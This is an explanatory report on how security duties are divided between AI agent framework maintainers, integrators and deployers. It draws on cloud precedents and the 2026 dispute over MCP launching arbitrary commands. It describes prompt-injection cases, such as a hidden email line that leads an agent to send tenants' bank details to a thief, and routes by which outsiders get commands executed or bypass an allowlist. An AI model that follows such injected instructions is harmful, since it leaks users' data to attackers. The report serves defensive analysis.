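# Shared responsibility between the maintainers of AI agent frameworks and the developers who build on them

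## The parties behind an AI agent and what each one controls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading a file, sending an email or running a command. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent works in steps and uses the result of each to choose the next, until it has finished the task or needs an answer from a person. Most agents have more than one maker. One company trains the model, another publishes the software kit that connects the model to tools, outsiders write many of the tools, and a developer joins the parts into a product that another organisation may run. Shared responsibility means dividing the work of keeping such a system safe among these parties. The term comes from cloud computing, where the provider secures the data centres and the customer secures what it runs in them.

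Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the company that makes the Claude models, lists four components of an agent: the model, the tools, the environment the agent runs in, and the "harness", meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a report for the United Nations University, uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software between the model's output and an action in the outside world. That software tracks the task, determines which proposed actions go ahead, and stores what the agent needs to resume after an interruption. Framework maintainers publish much of it.

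Six parties make, connect or use these components. The right-hand column below follows one imaginary agent that a property management firm uses to read tenants' emails, book repairs and send replies.

| Party | What it supplies or decides | In the property firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains the language model and usually runs it | The AI company whose model reads the emails |
| Framework maintainer | Publishes the software kit or protocol on which developers build agents | The company, foundation or volunteers behind the kit |
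| Tool or server provider | Writes the functions that the agent can call | The author of the mailbox connector |
| Integrator | Chooses and joins the parts, writes the instructions, sets the permissions | A software contractor |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to use and gives it access to accounts and data | The property firm |
| User | Sets the task and, where the agent asks, approves or refuses an action | An employee at the firm |

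One organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic trains models, publishes developer kits and sells finished agents, and many firms build the agents they deploy. In other cases, a maintainer may never learn who its integrators are. The LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI kits, which are among the systems Liu compares, all carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the code without asking.

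The type of kit also changes what an integrator decides. In what Liu calls a workflow, the integrator writes the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in some of them. In a harness, the model chooses the sequence and the integrator sets the conditions under which it may act, so the integrator has to anticipate dangerous combinations of actions.

### The Model Context Protocol

Much of the dispute over responsibility concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic published it in 2024 and later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. MCP is meant to spare developers from writing a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool.

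The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has three components. The host is the application that the person uses, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. The server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the same machine or over the internet. The client is a connector inside the host, which runs a separate client for each server. According to MCP's *Architecture* (2026) page, the host controls the connections, enforces security policy, handles consent and keeps the full conversation. A server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers.

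The maintainers made this division deliberately. Their first design principle is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", with the complicated work left to the host. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were more than 16,000 public servers by August 2025. Volunteers and small developers had written the vast majority, and the sites that listed them had no robust auditing. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main developer kits. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is not a count of developers, but it gives an idea of how widely a single default setting can spread.

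The Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows a convention in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. Under the protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, servers MUST validate their inputs and control access, while a human SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol's general overview states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives such words their technical force only in capitals. The maintainers also acknowledge that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Whoever builds the host therefore decides whether a person ever sees a confirmation prompt.

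### The path of one tool call

Suppose the employee asks the property firm's agent to book a plumber for flat 12 and tell the tenant the time. By then, each client has already asked its server for a list of tools, and each server has returned every tool's name, description and formal input specification. The server's author wrote these descriptions, and the model will read them. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that, in OpenAI's service, the definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. An integrator who distrusts a server can leave it out at this point, before the model calls any tool.

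The integrator's code first receives the employee's request, combines it with the instructions and the tool list, and sends everything to the model. The deployer has already decided which employees have access and which mailbox and calendar the agent can reach. The user can still withdraw or reword the request.

Next the model picks a tool. The provider's training shapes this choice, and the provider can train the model to decline suspicious actions. But Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." For the booking, it produces a structured request with the name of a tool and the arguments, perhaps a calendar tool, a date and an address. The model receives only the tool's description, not its code, so the provider cannot train it to detect a calendar tool whose behavior differs from its description.

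The request then reaches the harness, which either executes it or does not. An integrator who writes this part by hand can add a check, such as a list of permitted addresses, a spending limit, or a prompt asking the employee to confirm. Many integrators use a maintainer's code instead. Anthropic's tool runner, which is still in beta, executes tools automatically when the model calls them, and Anthropic recommends it for most purposes. Frameworks exist to provide this kind of convenience, but they also give the maintainer part of the decision, because the maintainer's default applies unless the integrator changes it. The maintainer can stop the call through the default, the integrator can stop it by adding a check, and the user can refuse it if the maintainer or integrator has built a confirmation prompt.

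If nobody stops the call, the client sends it to the server, whose code carries it out. The server's author can reject malformed input, require proper credentials and limit the rate of calls, but cannot judge whether the employee wanted the booking, because under MCP the server does not receive the conversation. The server receives the same instruction to email an outside address whether the employee asked for it or a stranger tricked the model into it, and the email cannot be recalled once sent.

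Finally, the result returns through the client and the harness to the model, which either calls another tool or writes its answer. MCP's maintainers recommend that clients log tool use and validate results before the model receives them. The integrator writes that validation check too, or inherits it from the framework.

Anthropic runs the code for web search and a few other tools on its own machines, and usually reports a call to the integrator's program only after the call has finished. The model provider is then also the tool provider, and the integrator's main decision is whether to switch the tool on.

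Several parties could have stopped a wrong booking, but each would have judged it from a different part of the record. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same pattern along the whole supply chain, in which developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, and the users, who do know, may never hear of the failures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. The integrator comes closest to seeing that combination but is often the smaller and less expert firm.

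### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. An email to the property firm might contain a line, in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to send every tenant's bank details to an outside address. The agent opens the email while looking for the complaint from flat 12. A vulnerable model follows the instruction, and the harness receives a well-formed request to send a message.

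Engineers have faced related problems before. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the exchange by whistling the right tones. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a new system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases suffered from SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form meant for a name or address. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which mark the entry as data so that the database never executes it.

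Language models have no such marking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's email. Training can make a model favour some passages over others, but it does not create a boundary between them. The post concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

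This makes it hard to assign responsibility by finding the faulty part. In the property firm's case, the mailbox server delivered the email accurately, and the framework forwarded a valid request. The integrator connected tools that the firm had asked for, and the model behaved in a way that models are known to behave some of the time. An outsider wrote the harmful sentence, and nobody may ever find that person. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that attackers can exploit the confusion over responsibility by designing an attack so that no single link in the chain looks responsible.

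The danger may also come from a combination of tools that no tool author chose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, repeats the "lethal trifecta" rule of thumb, which says that risk rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A mailbox reader, a tenant database and an email sender are each ordinary products, but the integrator who puts all three into one agent creates the route through which the bank details leak.

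Framework maintainers can also help close that route, because they can build limits on agents once for everyone who uses the framework. David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that restrict what the agent can do even if text misleads it. One proposal is to reduce an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so that an agent reading a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger could. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design, CaMeL, that turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that outside text cannot quietly take over the commands. Strict limits make agents less useful, and the Forum doubts that such limits alone can strike the right balance between security and usefulness.

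Anthropic concludes that defence against prompt injection depends on choices by every party involved. As a model company, it has an interest in that conclusion, which spreads the burden, but there is also independent evidence for it. When Zhao and colleagues tested malicious MCP servers on several combinations of host and model, the attacks' success depended jointly on the host's design, the model's safety training and the user's alertness.

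### Operating a control, answering for it and paying

If every party has some part in prevention, the question "who is responsible?" needs to be more exact, because writers on agents often fail to distinguish three senses of "responsible". A party may be responsible for operating a control, which means setting the permission, running the check or reading the log. It may be responsible for answering for the control, which means explaining a failure to customers, a superior or an authority, regardless of who did the work. Or it may be responsible for paying for the damage.

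*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mixes different senses of "responsibility" in a single sentence. It gives the agent the "ultimate responsibility" to shield the user from harm and clean up any mess, and the user the "final responsibility" for using the whole chain of services. These claims are compatible only if the first means preventing and repairing harm and the second means accepting the risk of using the system. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for language-model applications, mostly treats responsibility as accountability. It pairs each party with the records others can use to hold it to account, such as test reports for the model provider, application logs for the developer, and written policies and audit trails for the deploying organisation. Good records of this kind show who decided what, but they do not determine who pays for any harm.

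With the property firm's agent, a different party can hold each of the three roles. Suppose the contractor runs the agent as a service and maintains a rule that lets it email only approved addresses. One of the contractor's staff switches the rule off by mistake. The agent then follows the hidden line in the email and sends tenants' bank details to a thief. The contractor operated the control. The property firm has to answer to its tenants, who gave it their bank details and have never heard of the contractor. A tenant whose account the thief empties bears the loss, unless a bank, an insurer or one of the two firms reimburses them. The framework maintainer has none of the three roles, although it could have published a kit that blocks email to unknown addresses until someone deliberately allows them.

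Reed and colleagues observe that organisations have usually held people responsible for what they control, and that autonomous AI can separate responsibility from control. They would still hold the organisation that uses the AI mainly responsible, but would also weigh what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This leaves three questions about how a framework maintainer and an integrator share responsibility. What must the maintainer make safe, and what may it leave to the integrator? If the maintainer knows of a danger and doesn't remove it, is it enough to inform the integrator? If harm occurs, which of them bears the loss, given that the user or a bystander will bear it if neither does?

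## How cloud providers divide security with their customers

Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* recounts that when companies first moved their systems to the cloud, there was confusion about whether the provider or the customer would be liable for a breach. The industry settled on holding both responsible, each for its own part, and some writers on AI now propose the same approach.

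Under its *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that splits one physical machine among many customers. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, which covers its data, applications, users' permissions and the settings that AWS lets it change.

The customer inherits some controls from AWS, such as the locks on a data centre. Other controls are "shared", which means that both parties do the same kind of work, each at its own layer. AWS patches its infrastructure, the customer patches its own operating system, and each trains its own staff. This division is clearer than in the property firm's agent, where several parties could have stopped the same tool call. The AWS page also covers only operating controls, not who must answer to a person whose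 data leaks or who pays.

### One file in three kinds of service

Suppose the property firm keeps a spreadsheet of its tenants' bank details in the cloud. It could rent a bare virtual machine and run its own file server there, which is called infrastructure as a service. It could use a managed platform such as Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service. Or it could subscribe to a ready-made property management application that also stores documents, which is called software as a service.

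| Task | Rented machine | Managed storage | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Patch the operating system | Firm | Provider | Provider |
| Patch the software that serves the file | Firm | Provider | Provider |
| Encrypt the file | Firm | Firm chooses among the provider's options | Usually the provider |
| Decide who may open the file | Firm | Firm | Firm |
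| Decide whether bank details belong there at all | Firm | Firm | Firm |

The firm's share shrinks from left to right, but the firm is always responsible for permissions. If an employee makes the spreadsheet public, anyone on the internet can read it, whether it is in the finished application or on the rented machine. Most of the best-known cloud breaches began with this kind of mistake, in settings that the provider had left to the customer.

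The provider decides how to divide security responsibilities and can change the division. In March 2019, AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* listed S3 as infrastructure and required customers to perform "all of the necessary security configuration and management tasks". The current version classifies S3 as an "abstracted" service, in which AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and customers manage their data and permissions. S3 customers never had an operating system to patch, so AWS changed its description of S3 more than the service itself.

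### Storage buckets open to the public

S3 keeps files in containers called buckets. Jeff Barr of AWS writes in *Heads-Up*, a post about the 2023 change, that buckets have always been private by default. A bucket became public because a customer opened it, either through a policy covering the whole bucket or through an access control list, an older kind of permission. Some customers had good reason to do this, such as serving the pictures on a website. But the same line in a script would open a bucket of bank details, and S3 could not detect which the customer intended.

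AWS added a setting called Block Public Access in 2018 and a way to switch off access control lists in 2021. It recommended both and made them the default for buckets created through its web console, but not for buckets created through code. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), published on 13 December, announced that the defaults would soon apply to every new bucket. The rollout began on 5 April 2023, and AWS (2023) reported on 28 April that it had reached all regions.

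Since then, S3 has rejected any attempt to make a new bucket public until someone removes the block, which takes a separate command and a separate permission. Customers can still expose files in a new bucket, but doing so now takes two deliberate steps instead of one. AWS did not change existing buckets, so a bucket that a customer opened by mistake in 2016 would have stayed open.

The change very probably made accidents with new buckets rarer, because the code blocks the most common route to them. But Barr's post gives no count of public buckets before the change, and AWS could hardly have had a later count when it announced the rollout. AWS had recommended the safe setting for more than four years before applying it automatically, and it would not have needed the default if all customers had followed the advice. The default also had little downside, since AWS believed that most applications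 needed neither public buckets nor access control lists.

### Capital One

Capital One, a large American bank, moved its systems to the cloud around 2015, according to Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020). In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, broke through the bank's firewall. International Business Times reported that the breach affected more than 106 million people in the United States and Canada. Under AWS's model, customers are responsible for configuring their own firewalls.

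Regulators also held the customer responsible. In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC (2020) found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before it moved to the cloud and had been slow to correct the deficiencies. Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020) adds that the deficiencies included the design of network security controls. CIO Dive reported that the Federal Reserve gave the bank's board 90 days to submit a written plan for better risk management. The fine went to the US Treasury, not to the people whose data Thompson had accessed.

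AWS could also have made the theft harder. The fine does not imply otherwise, because the OCC supervises banks and was therefore examining what the bank had done wrong. The weakness in the firewall let Thompson send requests to the metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can collect its own temporary credentials. That service answered any request that appeared to come from the machine itself. In November 2019 AWS released a second version, which requires the caller to obtain a session token first and so stops most requests that an outsider relays through a badly configured firewall.

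But the first version kept working unless customers chose to turn it off, so for years the improvement depended on the same customers whose mistakes had made it necessary. The OCC's announcement deals only with the bank's own management, so it doesn't show how many later thefts the second version has prevented.

### Snowflake

Snowflake sells companies a service for storing and analysing large amounts of data. From April 2024, a criminal group logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts with genuine usernames and passwords. The group had obtained most of them from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated. TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024) reports that Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they might have lost data. At least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had previously had credentials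 exposed, and many of the passwords had not changed for as long as four years. The affected customers did not require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* lists Ticketmaster, Santander and Advance Auto Parts among the victims. The telecoms company AT&T (2024) announced the theft of call and text records for nearly all its cellular customers. The plaintiffs in the later lawsuits say more than 500 million people were affected.

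Snowflake said throughout that it had found no evidence of a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach in its own platform, and investigations by the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike supported this. Under the shared responsibility model, the failure then belongs to the customers, who had kept old passwords and did not use the option to restrict logins to trusted locations.

Yet Snowflake had made it hard for customers to enforce MFA, the most important part of their share of security. Until July 2024, each user had to enrol personally, and a company's administrator could not make enrolment compulsory. In iTWire's *Snowflake admins can now make MFA mandatory, thank goodness* (2024), a chief information officer whose company used Snowflake complained that an administrator could only "ask and ask and remind people over and over again".

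Snowflake then changed its position in stages. On 9 July 2024 it announced a policy that let administrators require MFA across an account. From October 2024 it required MFA by default for human users in new accounts, except trial accounts. In December it promised to block all password-only logins by November 2025. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* records two delays, first to August 2026 and then to October 2026, the second after customers complained that the milestones were too complex. The final phase overrides the customer's choice, except in trial and "reader" accounts.

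The delay occurred because many of the logins came from unattended programs, which cannot enter a code from a phone. Keboola's *Action Required* (2026), a notice from a data company whose clients use Snowflake, warned that automated jobs still relying on a password would start to fail in September 2026. Keboola offered to handle much of the change itself, but it could migrate only the connections it could see. A safe setting at launch would have avoided this disruption, but by 2026 thousands of working systems may have depended on the unsafe one.

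The main argument for the new default is that this group needed only passwords, and a thief who has only a password cannot get past a second factor. The statistical evidence is much weaker. Snowflake's *What’s New in Security* reports a "significant increase" in customers adopting MFA but gives no number, and the company declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used it. Even a precise adoption figure would not measure thefts. A fairer test would compare account takeovers among customers who joined just before and just after October 2024. Snowflake should be able to make that comparison, because its *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes a tool that shows administrators which of their users have logged in with only a password in the past 90 days.

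As for guidance, MFA was available to every Snowflake user before the thefts. Availability did not protect the customers who had left it off.

So far, the visible costs have fallen on the customers. Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) reports that Advance Auto Parts will pay $10 million and the retailer Neiman Marcus $3.5 million to settle. In December 2025 the US District Court for the District of Montana dismissed the Advance Auto plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake (*Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025), and it did the same for the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs. Both sides had asked for the dismissals, so the court did not decide who was at fault.

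Snowflake still faced other claims. In October 2025 the same court let a consumer class action proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). It also let parents and students from Los Angeles pursue negligence and consumer protection claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports. These rulings only allow the plaintiffs to try to prove their claims.

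### Clear duties and convenient blame

Supporters of the shared responsibility model value its clarity. Pa, a specialist in AI governance writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, argues that it reduces ambiguity and lets each organisation put its resources where its duties lie. Where the division is unclear, vendors may deny responsibility. The Security Boulevard article, whose author's company looks for flaws in AI products, reports that almost all AI vendors responded to the company's findings by saying that the problem was not theirs. They accepted responsibility for the model itself but treated prompt injection as "out of scope". With a published division, researchers would at least know whom to approach, and customers would know which gaps to fill before going live. Partly because nobody disputed which work was Capital One's, its regulators could identify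 specific work that the bank had failed to do.

Critics object that the provider decides which security tasks fall to the customer and can then cite that division when something goes wrong. After the Snowflake thefts, Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* described the victims as organisations that had "failed to pay proper attention" to their credentials. But one of the lawsuits, the *Gianne v Neiman Marcus complaint* (2024), alleges, among other failures, that Snowflake did not automatically require MFA. A single company that leaves MFA off has probably been careless, but when well over a hundred do so, the provider could have predicted the mistake, and only the provider was in a position to see the pattern across all of them.

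Plaintiffs have also cited "shared responsibility" to argue that the provider is responsible for a breach. The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation* page quotes the panel that brought the federal cases together. The panel expected Snowflake's own practices to be particularly important, given the common allegation that a "shared responsibility" model makes Snowflake jointly responsible with its clients. On that reading, the provider owes a duty to the people whose data is in the database, while providers usually use the term to mean that customers bear part of the duty.

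Some providers now describe the division differently. Snowflake announced a move from shared responsibility to "shared destiny", in which it does more to secure customers' accounts, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* refers to the company's commitment to "shared fate". Neither phrase commits a provider to pay for anything. The changed defaults are more substantial. AWS and Snowflake each took over a setting that they had earlier left to customers, which makes it hard to argue that the setting had to be the customer's job. The shared responsibility model is still useful for telling customers what to do today, but it is a poor guide to which party could prevent a mistake most easily.

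### Do the same conditions hold for agents?

The cloud division of security works as well as it does because of several conditions that its advocates seldom list. An agent that a provider runs on its own machines meets most of these conditions, but a free library that an integrator downloads meets very few.

| Condition | Hosted agent platform | Free library |
|---|---|---|
| Code enforces the boundary between the parties | Around the agent, but not inside the model | Mostly not |
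| The customer has a paid contract | Yes | No |
| Outside auditors check the provider's share | Often, for the infrastructure | Seldom, though anyone can read the code |
| The provider can see and change running systems | Yes | No |
| The customer can predict how the product behaves | Only in part | Only in part |

AWS Security Agent, a service that looks for weaknesses in a customer's software, is an example of the hosted kind. AWS applies its usual division of responsibility to it almost word for word. AWS protects the infrastructure, the AI models and the agents that carry out the tests, and outside auditors regularly verify its security. The customer manages access, protects the documents and code it supplies, decides which applications the service monitors, and acts on the findings. AWS's permission system enforces much of this division by preventing customers from tampering with the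 underlying machines and the agent from entering accounts it hasn't been given access to.

A cloud provider's systems are separated from its customers', but a library runs inside the developer's own program, usually with all of that program's permissions, and the developer can change any line of it. When the maintainer's documentation says that a check is the developer's job, that sentence may be the only boundary between their responsibilities. The same is true of MCP's security principles.

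A cloud customer pays for the provider's share of the security work and can invoke a contract if the provider neglects it. LangGraph and similar kits carry the MIT licence, which supplies the software "as is" and disclaims any warranty. Unpaid volunteers can reasonably refuse duties that AWS accepts for a fee, but a wealthy company that gives a library away to attract customers to its paid products has a weaker case for refusing them. Nobody normally commissions an audit of a free library, either. Its users can inspect the code, unlike AWS's customers, but a small contractor is unlikely to have the time or the skill.

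The two kinds of product differ most in how much their providers can see of what customers do. Snowflake could identify accounts that still used passwords alone, warn their administrators and eventually block those logins. It has begun to do something similar for agents. *Snowflake unveils platform upgrades for CoCo, CoWork* (MacAndrew, 2026) describes new checks on how customers configure their agents, which credentials the agents use and whether they reach private data. The maintainer of a free library can do none of this. If it finds a dangerous default, it can publish a warning and a new release, but the property firm's contractor may not read the warning or install the release.

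Neither kind of product fully meets the last condition. S3 returns the same error every time it receives a request to make a protected bucket public, so a customer who has configured it correctly can rely on the result. But an agent with unchanged permissions may handle a thousand emails properly and then follow a hidden instruction in the next one. The provider of a hosted platform can limit the damage through tighter permissions, but cannot guarantee that a correctly configured agent will behave correctly. The cloud model treats most failures on the customer's side as configuration errors, whereas a customer using an agent can lose data without having made one.

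Of the cloud providers' practices, safe defaults transfer best to agent frameworks, because maintainers can set them without a contract, an audit or visibility into running systems. AWS's change to S3's defaults protected only new buckets. A framework that disabled dangerous functions by default in its next release would likewise protect new projects, and it would protect older ones once they were upgraded.

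## The dispute over commands launched by the Model Context Protocol

In 2026 the security firm OX Security asked Anthropic to change how MCP starts programs on a computer. It wanted a safe setting built in once for everyone, like the one AWS had added to its storage buckets. Anthropic declined, and several other makers of agent software gave OX much the same answer. The two sides agree on how the software behaves but disagree about whether the maintainer or the integrator should make that behaviour safe.

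### How a line of configuration becomes a running program

MCP offers the standard input/output (STDIO) transport for local servers, which run on the same machine as the agent. The client starts the server as a process, and they exchange messages through the channels that the operating system uses to pass text between programs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends STDIO for local servers because it lets only the client that started a server access it.

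The integrator gives the client a command to run, such as the name of a programming language followed by the name of the server's file. Cantina, a security company, found that the official Python and TypeScript software development kits (SDKs) have the operating system start a process with this command without first checking that the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the SDK returns an error, but only after the program has run. The new process normally has the same rights as the application that started it, including access to the same files and passwords.

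Running the command is harmless as long as only the integrator can write it. If the property firm's contractor puts the command for the mailbox connector in a file that nobody else can edit, the kit starts that connector and nothing else. But if the contractor adds a settings page where staff can connect new tools by typing in a command, anyone who can reach that page can run any program they choose on the contractor's machine. If the page requires no login, that may include anyone on the internet. The kit behaves the same way in both cases because it receives the command as text, with no record of who wrote it.

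An outsider can also change the configuration through the agent. Coding assistants often keep their list of MCP servers in a file they can edit, so a prompt injection on a web page may lead the assistant to add a server to the list. Cantina cites an advisory in which the makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, described this route. They responded by preventing the assistant from writing to such files without approval.

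### OX Security's findings

OX Security's research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that let its users configure a STDIO server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, the OX researchers first suspected an adapter by LangChain, a company that makes agent frameworks, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's code. In mid-April 2026 they published the results in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. *Ox Security Report*, a flyingpenguin blog post on the full report, gives some of the calculations behind the headline figures.

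| Figure | How OX reached it |
|---|---|
| More than 150 million downloads | Apparently by adding up three packages: Anthropic's Python kit (73 million), LiteLLM (57 million) and FastMCP (22 million) |
| About 7,000 public servers | By searching Shodan, a search engine for systems exposed to the internet, which returned 7,374 |
| Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances | By an estimate, for which the announcement gives no method |
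| Ten listed vulnerabilities | By testing products built on MCP and reporting the flaws to their makers |
| Six live platforms | By running commands on services with real customers |
| 9 of 11 registries | By submitting a harmless test entry to directories of MCP servers |

The download figure is a poor measure of danger. Installing a package that depends on Anthropic's kit can download the kit too, so the sum may count some installations twice, and most of the programs involved may never let an outsider influence the command. The figure of 200,000 is even weaker evidence until OX explains it.

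The vulnerabilities are better evidence. OX Security rated nine of the ten "critical" and one "high". When it published, three products had a patch, one had added a warning, and six makers had received a report but had not released a fix. The list prints the same identifier for Bisheng and Jaaz, but the company's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives Jaaz a separate one. Other researchers also found this kind of mistake, and the advisory lists flaws they had reported separately during 2025 and 2026.

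OX showed that the mistake affected the six live platforms. One was Letta, a platform for building agents with memory. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that Letta's settings page offered only remote servers, but Letta's own machines still accepted a request for a local one. Letta's developers may not have realised that the option was open, and they have since closed it on their official site.

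The registry test concerns a different failure. A person who installs a malicious server has chosen to run it, and it can do damage however carefully the kit inspects the startup command. Preventing this is mainly the registry's job. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub was an exception in OX's testing and takes this as proof that a check on installation is possible. Few others seem to have followed. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX found no vetting by marketplaces in a later study of 15,465 public servers.

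OX has a commercial interest in the subject. After the research, it added features to its products that detect this pattern in customers' code. This is reason to be wary of the largest numbers, but it does not cast doubt on the individual flaws, several of which have been fixed by the makers of the affected software.

### What Anthropic said, and what the project's policy covers

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic had given MCP to the Linux Foundation the month before but still maintained the reference kits, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* points out. OX says it recommended a change at the source several times and that Anthropic refused. After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend using STDIO adapters "with caution". Anthropic did not object when OX announced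 that it would publish.

Anthropic's statements reached the public mainly through OX Security. In the shortest and most widely repeated one, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected". In a longer statement that flyingpenguin reproduces, Anthropic told OX that "this design does represent a secure default". Many news reports also quote Anthropic as saying that developers are responsible for cleaning up dangerous input, but that wording is OX's paraphrase.

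ITPro reports that Anthropic also told OX there was no valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file. That reasoning applies to a coding assistant that asks before it edits its configuration, but not to a web application in which a stranger enters the command and the machine's owner is never asked to approve it.

Whether the design is a "secure default" depends on what a default has to protect against. STDIO does not open a local server to the network, and an integrator has to write extra code before an outsider can choose the command. But the integrator can write that code without seeing a warning or having to change a setting. AWS now requires customers to remove a block before they can make a new storage bucket public, and OX wanted a comparable step for STDIO.

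Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the kit does not defend the client or the server against a malicious program at the other end of a STDIO connection, because a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It adds that the transport "is not a sandbox" (a closed environment that limits what a program can touch), and that whoever runs a server with reduced rights must enforce the limits. This trust boundary is clear, but it concerns two programs that are already connected. In OX's central cases, an outsider chooses which program will start, before any server exists, so the policy does not settle who should have stopped that outsider.

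Several other maintainers rejected OX's reports. LangChain told OX that application authors must validate input from untrusted sources, and the maintainers of FastMCP, a kit for building MCP servers, replied that the specification requires starting a process. Some makers argued that they deliberately run users' code in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other customers' data, but notes that an intruder could still use the machine's computing power, for instance to mine cryptocurrency.

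### The argument for changing the kits

OX's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The official kits run whatever command they receive, and nothing alerts an integrator who passes on an outsider's text.
2. Many integrators will not notice the danger by themselves.
3. Repairs to individual products are slow and often incomplete.
4. A change to the kits would protect every product built on them.
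5. The maintainers of the kits should therefore make the change.

Cantina's reading of the code supports the claim about the kits. The claim about integrators is also plausible, since OX made more than 30 disclosures, and carelessness by a few teams is unlikely to explain a mistake that so many made separately. However, OX was looking for the mistake and did not report how many integrators had avoided it.

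OX's best example of an incomplete repair is Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers knew of the risk and allowed only certain commands, but OX bypassed this restriction by using a permitted command that can start other programs. flyingpenguin regards this as the most important case because Flowise had done what the maintainers ask of developers and still failed.

The weakest premise is OX's claim that a change would protect downstream projects "instantly", because a new release of a kit protects only the products whose developers install it. The change would still save thousands of teams from designing the same protection separately, which some would get wrong, as Flowise did.

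How much a change would help depends on which change. OX made four proposals, and the published accounts describe them slightly differently.

Under manifest-only execution, the kit would refuse free-form commands and start only servers described in a manifest, a file prepared in advance. A related suggestion is to have users pick from a list of commands fixed by the developer. On the contractor's settings page, staff could then choose only "mailbox" or "calendar". This would close the main route of attack, provided that outsiders cannot edit the manifest. It would also break any application meant to let users add servers its developer doesn't know about.

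Under the proposal for a list of allowed commands, the kit would block high-risk programs by default. Flowise shows why such a list is hard to write: many MCP servers start through general-purpose tools that can run almost anything. Leaving those tools off the list would stop ordinary servers, and including them would require strict rules about their arguments. SecurityWeek describes OX's proposal on this point as a sandbox for commands, which would limit the damage from a bad command without having to detect it.

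A "dangerous mode" switch would require developers to opt in, by setting a parameter, before using a command assembled from changing input. The switch would be easy to build, but the kit cannot distinguish a command that the developer typed from one that a stranger typed. It would have to require the switch for every command or rely on developers to recognise their own risky code. A developer in a hurry might also copy the parameter from an example without thinking.

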